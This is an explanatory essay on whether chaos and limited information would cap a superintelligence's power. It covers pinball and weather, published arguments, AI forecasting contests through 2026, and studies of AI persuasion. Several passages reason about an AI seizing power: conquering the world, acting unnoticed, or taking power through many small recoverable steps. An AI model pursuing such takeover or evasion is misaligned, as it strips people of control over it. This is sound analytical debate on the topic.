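After *N* bounces, the error is at least 5<sup>*N*</sup> times its original size. An error the size of an atom, about 10<sup>−10</sup> meters, grows by a factor of 244 million in 12 bounces, to 2.4 cm. A ball that the player expects to hit the center of a disk could then miss the disk.

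The same formula gives the number of bounces before a starting error grows to the radius of a disk.

| Error in the starting position | Bounces before the error reaches 2 cm |
|---|---|
| 1 millimeter | 1.9 |
| 0.1 millimeters | 3.3 |
| 1 micrometer | 6.2 |
| 1 nanometer | 10.4 |
| 0.1 nanometers, about the width of an atom | 11.9 |

Each extra bounce requires a measurement five times as precise, so a camera a thousand times better would add only about four bounces.

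A faster computer would not let the player predict any more bounces. If she knew the starting position exactly, she could follow the ball with a straightedge and compass. A computer needs about 0.7 more decimal digits for each bounce to stop its rounding errors from growing too large. A thousand bounces would therefore take about 700 extra digits, which an ordinary laptop can handle easily. But the laptop would still start from a slightly wrong position, so the player's uncertainty is factual, as with the covered coin.

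Heninger overstates the effect of quantum uncertainty in calling 12 bounces a limit in principle. The argument is that the uncertainty principle prevents anyone from placing the ball more precisely than the width of an atom. But by a rough calculation, the principle would let someone place an object as heavy as an 80-gram steel ball about ten million times more precisely than that. An atom's width may still be a fair practical limit, since the ball and the disks are made of vibrating atoms. The correction makes little difference to the conclusion, because ten million times the precision adds only ten bounces.

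Some people are nevertheless much better at pinball than others. Heninger explains that professional players catch the ball with the flippers and aim it at ramps that return it to them, which keeps it away from the parts of the table where they can't predict its path.

### Arguments that information would limit a superintelligence

A system is chaotic if small uncertainties about it grow exponentially. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, argue that chaos limits some abilities at any level of intelligence. Their main examples are pinball and the weather. Simulations predict the weather fairly well for a few days, but after about 10 days they do worse than a guess based on past weather at the same place. In simple chaotic systems, a forecaster can still predict averages and how often each outcome will occur, but in others these statistics also change unpredictably.

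Heninger and Johnson think the same problem may apply to people. Single neurons and small networks of them can behave chaotically, though nobody knows how far this affects the brain as a whole. If chaos makes important parts of human behavior unpredictable, even a superintelligence would find it hard to control a person precisely over a long period.

In *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman expect skill in planning to matter most over medium time spans. Simple rules predict the near future well enough, and nobody can predict the far future much better than simple rules do. An AI engineer could therefore be far better than a human one, while an AI chief executive would have a much smaller advantage, if any. They add that an AI with long-term plans of its own would be competing against people with AI tools.

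Barak and Edelman draw their evidence from the cognitive tests that Swedish men took for the army. Chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees had scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average, and doctors about 1.2, although the executives earned three times as much. Barak and Edelman reason that if processing information were the key to running a company, executives would come from the top 0.1% of scorers. But these figures are weak evidence about a system far outside the range of human ability, because they cover only that range and because companies also choose executives for other qualities. One reader objected that an AI would need only one long-term plan that people could not match, so the argument holds only if no such plan exists.

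The neuroscientist Erik Hoel argues in The Intrinsic Perspective's *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario* that some contests are unwinnable at any level of intelligence. A superintelligence with only a king and pawns would lose at chess to a casual player. Hoel thinks it would probably also lose consistently to great human players at the war game StarCraft if it started 30 seconds late. He compares a lone AI trying to conquer the world to a StarCraft player who starts with one unit on a map covered with enemy bases, and asks how the AI could succeed if it can't even predict next week's weather. The weather example is odd, since a week falls within the 10 days that Heninger and Johnson allow. People can also badly misjudge which handicaps are decisive, as the odds-chess programs showed.

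Timothy Lee, a journalist with a degree in computer science, thinks chess has misled people about AI because its rules are simple and no information is hidden, so more computing power always helps. He argues in *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world*, published in Understanding AI, that knowledge is scarcer than computing power in most other work. A physics student who has learned everything in 20 textbooks would not reach a superhuman understanding by reading 180 more, because they would contain little she doesn't know. Going further requires experiments, as when Thomas Edison tried 1,600 materials in his search for a good light bulb filament. Much valuable knowledge is also in private databases and people's heads. Lee therefore expects many AI systems with different strengths rather than one that outdoes everyone at everything.

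*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, treats AI as a technology like electricity (Berkman Klein Center, 2025). Narayanan and Kapoor believe that chance in the events themselves gives many important tasks a high "irreducible error", and that people are already close to this limit. They make the testable prediction that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly when the people work in teams and have simple automated tools. They make the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical response from 2026, quotes the relevant passages.

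Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, accepts many of these limits but expects powerful AI to speed up science enormously. Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, borrows an idea from economics. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots, and in the same way intelligence brings small returns when something else is scarce. He lists five things that could be:

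- **Time.** Cells grow and machines run at their own speed, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- **Data.** Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- **Predictability.** Even a very powerful AI could see only slightly further ahead than people can in a chaotic system.
- **Human consent.** Laws, habits and governments can slow or stop an idea that works.
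- **Physical possibility.** Nothing travels faster than light, and computation requires a minimum amount of energy.

Missing data and unpredictability are shortages of information, like those in poker and markets. Slow experiments also cause a shortage, because they delay new facts. But Amodei thinks most of these limits weaken over time, because intelligence can find ways around them.

### Acting without a long forecast

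A reader of Hoel's essay pointed out that nobody needs to predict the weather if their plan works in any weather, and that small nudges can control a system too complicated to predict. Suppose a player in the pinball game could measure the ball's position to within 0.1 millimeters and nudge it back on course, just as precisely, after every two bounces. The error would reach only about 2.5 millimeters before each correction, so the ball could stay among the disks indefinitely, even though nobody could predict where it would be four bounces after the last nudge.

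The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave Lee a similar answer about engineering. Lee had doubted that a superintelligence could design tiny machines without years of trial and error. Bostrom replied that a smarter designer could choose structures that work even if some measurements are slightly wrong, much as Lego bricks click into place without precise positioning. Lee was unconvinced and thought most of the work would still require a great deal of human help.

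Steering a system requires someone to keep observing it and be able to act on it, and others may notice the nudges. An AI trying to go unnoticed would therefore have fewer chances to make corrections than a pinball player who can act freely.

An intelligent system can also collect the facts it lacks. Amodei describes a "virtual biologist" that designs experiments, directs laboratory robots and invents new measuring techniques, and he warns against thinking of AI as only a way to analyze existing data. He estimates that roughly one major discovery a year drives more than half of all progress in biology, and that many more talented researchers could increase the rate tenfold or more. One of his examples is the gene-editing technique CRISPR. Biologists had known about the bacterial immune system behind it since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize that they could use it to edit genes.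 They apparently lacked the idea, since the basic fact was already public.

In Howard's terms, a better reasoner should also be better at judging which facts are worth obtaining. That can make many experiments unnecessary, but it doesn't make a clinical trial finish sooner.

A small advantage can also add up. A bettor who wins 52% of her even-money $1 bets still has a 48% chance of losing the next one. But after 10,000 bets she can expect to be $400 ahead, with a standard deviation of $100, so she is almost certain to have made money. This only works if the contest repeats and no single loss ends it. A trading firm meets those conditions, but an AI that could try to seize power only once would not, unless the attempt consisted of many small steps and it could recover from failing at any one of them.

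### How much a little data can reveal

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *That Alien Message* (2008) that people underestimate how much a superior mind could infer from very little evidence. He claimed that a superintelligence watching webcam video of a falling apple would, by the third frame, have considered general relativity as a plausible hypothesis. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, a later reply on the forum LessWrong, objects that there are limits to how fast any reasoner can learn from data.

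Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity differ by roughly one part in a billion in what they predict for an apple falling near the Earth's surface. If the webcam shows the apple's position to one part in a thousand, no amount of analysis of those frames can reveal which theory is right. Yudkowsky said only that the superintelligence would have Einstein's theory in mind, not that it could tell which theory was right. It takes computation and a good method to come up with theories that fit the data, and more data to choose between them.

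Having the theory early is still valuable because it shows which data to collect. Someone who had thought of general relativity would know to photograph stars near the Sun during an eclipse, because its predictions for their apparent positions differ measurably from those of Newtonian gravity.

### AI forecasters against human experts

Forecasting contests test some of these claims directly. Entrants give probabilities for events that have not happened yet, so a language model cannot have seen the answers in training. *ForecastBench* (2024) introduced one such test, with 1,000 questions that a program generates and regularly updates. At the time, expert human forecasters beat the best language model.

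By 2026 the gap had narrowed or closed, depending on the test.

| Contest | Human side | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench, 2024 | Expert forecasters | Humans ahead |
| Metaculus bot tournament, spring 2026 | Metaculus's Pro Forecasters | Humans ahead |
| Metaculus Cup, spring 2026 | Open to anyone | Humans first and second, an AI third |
| ForecastBench, July 2026 | Superforecasters' results from 2024, adjusted | No clear difference |
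| Metaculus Cup, summer 2026 | Open to anyone | AIs first, second and fifth, humans third and fourth |

Metaculus is a website that collects forecasts and pays a selected group, its Pro Forecasters, to make them. In February, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI would overtake its general community by April 2026 and the Pros by mid-2027. In its spring tournament for forecasting programs, Metaculus then scored 173 bots on 297 questions about events between January and May, and the Pros were still ahead. The ten best bots had average scores between 13.2 and 18.9, but Metaculus reports that each score's margin of error spanned about 8.5 points, so the scores don't reliably rank these bots.

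Superforecasters are people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from them. The best system was Cassi AI's. If it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, luck alone would produce a result at least as favorable to the superforecasters as the one observed 41% of the time. For systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was 14% to 16%. These comparisons did not detect a difference in accuracy, but one could still exist.

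The comparison was also indirect, because the institute had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and had to estimate statistically how they would have done on newer questions. Warren Hatch of Good Judgment, the superforecasters' company, objects to this in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, which quotes the institute's confirmation that the newer systems and the superforecasters had no questions in common. He wants both sides to answer the same questions at the same time with the same access to information, and says no leading AI company has accepted his invitation. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer, but the objection is sound. The institute planned to question superforecasters again in fall 2026.

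People and programs answer the same questions in the seasonal Metaculus Cup. An AI won the cup for the first time on September 5, 2026, against hundreds of entrants, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. But a cup has only about fifty questions, so luck matters a great deal. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* compared the spring results with the standings partway through the summer. Only two humans and two AIs from the spring top ten were in the top ten again.

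Profits are a less reliable guide to forecasting skill. FutureSearch, whose AI finished fifth in the summer cup, had gained 6% since June on $100,000 it bet on the prediction market Kalshi. A developer at Preseen, another forecasting company, turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months. This made the news because it was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, but nobody reports how many people tried something similar and lost their money.

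### What this means for the predictions

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting. This now looks doubtful, because AI systems went from clearly behind to roughly level in about two years. But the results don't refute the prediction, since being level is consistent with it. Nobody has yet tested the best AI against a team of superforecasters with software of their own, which is the comparison Narayanan and Kapoor had most in mind. If people really are close to the limit of what anyone can predict, AI's progress should soon stop.

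The results hardly bear on Barak and Edelman's argument, because most of these questions were settled within months. Some older evidence suggests that skilled forecasters can predict considerably further ahead than others, at least within a year. The Hindustan Times describes a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, who found that superforecasters could tell which events would happen 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. In pinball, predicting five times as far ahead, ten bounces instead of two, would require a measurement about 390,000 times as precise. The superforecasters surely didn't have information that much better than everyone else's, so these events can't be as chaotic as a pinball over that period.

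Planning also requires conditional forecasts. A company deciding whether to cut its prices needs to know what would happen if it did and if it didn't. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year earlier, and they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Experts at the institute thought the systems were still behind the top superforecasters. Lee and Hoel's arguments concern experiments, private knowledge and physical resources, which a forecasting contest doesn't test.

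### Better reasoning or more news

An AI forecaster may do well because it reasons better or because it has read more. Metaculus came close to separating these explanations in its spring tournament, where eleven bots used the same model, DeepSeek-R1, but searched for news in different ways. Their scores were so close that chance could explain the differences. The choice of search service therefore seems to matter little, but the comparison doesn't show how much worse a model would forecast with no news at all.

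Metaculus surveyed 39 of the bots' developers and concluded that once everyone uses a leading model, the software around the model makes a much larger difference. That software decides what to look up, which questions to break into parts and how to combine several forecasts. Cassi's system works this way, and its improvements during 2026 included better ways of both gathering and combining information, so the gains from method and from information are mixed together.

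Information and computing power are also hard to separate because a program can use computing power to find information. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with Preseen, argues that AI's judgment is generally worse than a person's and that its main advantage is speed. A model can do research in half an hour that would take him a week. For one question, Preseen's program read election results in Amharic from documents published by Ethiopia's election board, and for another it followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travels. This information was public, and the program's human rivals could have found it with enough time and a translator, but they didn't.

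Other advantages of AI forecasters are easier to classify. Mantic, a British company, gives its AI data from behind paywalls, which is extra information that a human forecaster could also buy. Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* likewise credits AI forecasters' success to data from both public and private sources. Developers can also use computation to improve a program's method. They give it only the information available before some past event, see how well it predicts the event, change its instructions and try again. This doesn't work with a person who remembers how the event turned out.

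A clean test would give one model several different collections of documents and give several models the same collection. Until someone reports such a test for the best systems, we can't tell how much of their success came from thinking.

### How much room is left above the best people

Forecasters often measure accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability they gave and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, reports that Metaculus's Pro Forecasters score about 0.12 on mostly geopolitical questions, which is 0.13 better than always answering 50%. In an older study of American football, prediction markets were only 0.04 better than always answering 50%.

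The remaining 0.12 could be ignorance or chance. If every event really had an 86% chance of turning out one way, a forecaster who knew this would score

$$0.86\times0.14^2 + 0.14\times0.86^2 \approx 0.12$$

and nobody could do better. But if some further fact would show which of the events were the exceptions, a forecaster who had it could score close to zero. The score is the same in both cases, so it cannot show how much of the error is irreducible. The critic of Narayanan and Kapoor makes this point with proteins. Scientists' accuracy at predicting their shapes had stalled at about 40% before the AI program AlphaFold reached about 90%, so a long plateau in human performance was no proof of a natural limit.

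Daniel Reeves thinks people may already be near the limit of forecasting accuracy. In 2010, he and his colleagues found that prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only about 3% in football and 6% for films' box office receipts. Alexander replies that sports leagues use salary caps and player drafts to keep teams evenly matched, which makes games unusually hard to predict. He puts the chance that AI will go far beyond the best human forecasters at about 70%.

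Alexander guesses the size of the possible gain by comparing it with three earlier gains, including the improvement of chess programs since they first beat the world champion. If a prediction market gave a 50% chance to an event that then happened, he estimates that the best possible AI would on average have given it between 54% and 62%. He calls these figures rough and admits that he relied partly on AI for the arithmetic.

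The gain is larger than it sounds. An AI that gave one side of every such question a 64% chance, and was right 64% of the time, would assign an average probability of only 54% to the actual outcomes. To average 62%, it would need to give its chosen side about a 75% chance and be right that often, which would still leave it wrong on about a quarter of the questions. Either rate would be very profitable against a market that treated all these questions as coin tosses, at least until other traders began using the same AI.

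### Persuading people

Persuasion differs from forecasting because the AI tries to change what people do instead of predicting it. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a June 2026 preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues, reported that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations. Barak and Edelman had earlier compared persuasion to talking a dog out of a bone and doubted that a lot of intelligence would help, but the evidence since then is against them.

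*AI is Not Normal Technology* cites a 2025 experiment in which GPT-4 was more persuasive than people in most one-on-one debates. GPT-4 could tailor its arguments to its opponent, so some of that advantage may have come from information about the opponent.

Neither result settles Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, which was about persuading people to act against their own interests. They had already objected to treating donations as evidence, because people often give to charity willingly. Their critic also points to suicides that people have linked to conversations with chatbots, but those cases can't show whether an AI was more persuasive than a person would have been.

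An AI that talks to thousands of people can raise more money than a canvasser by using an argument that works slightly more often. It does not need to predict how any particular person will respond, so this is another case of a small advantage adding up without a long forecast. Heninger and Johnson doubted that an AI could control one person precisely for a long time, because it would have to keep predicting the same brain. These experiments did not attempt that kind of control.
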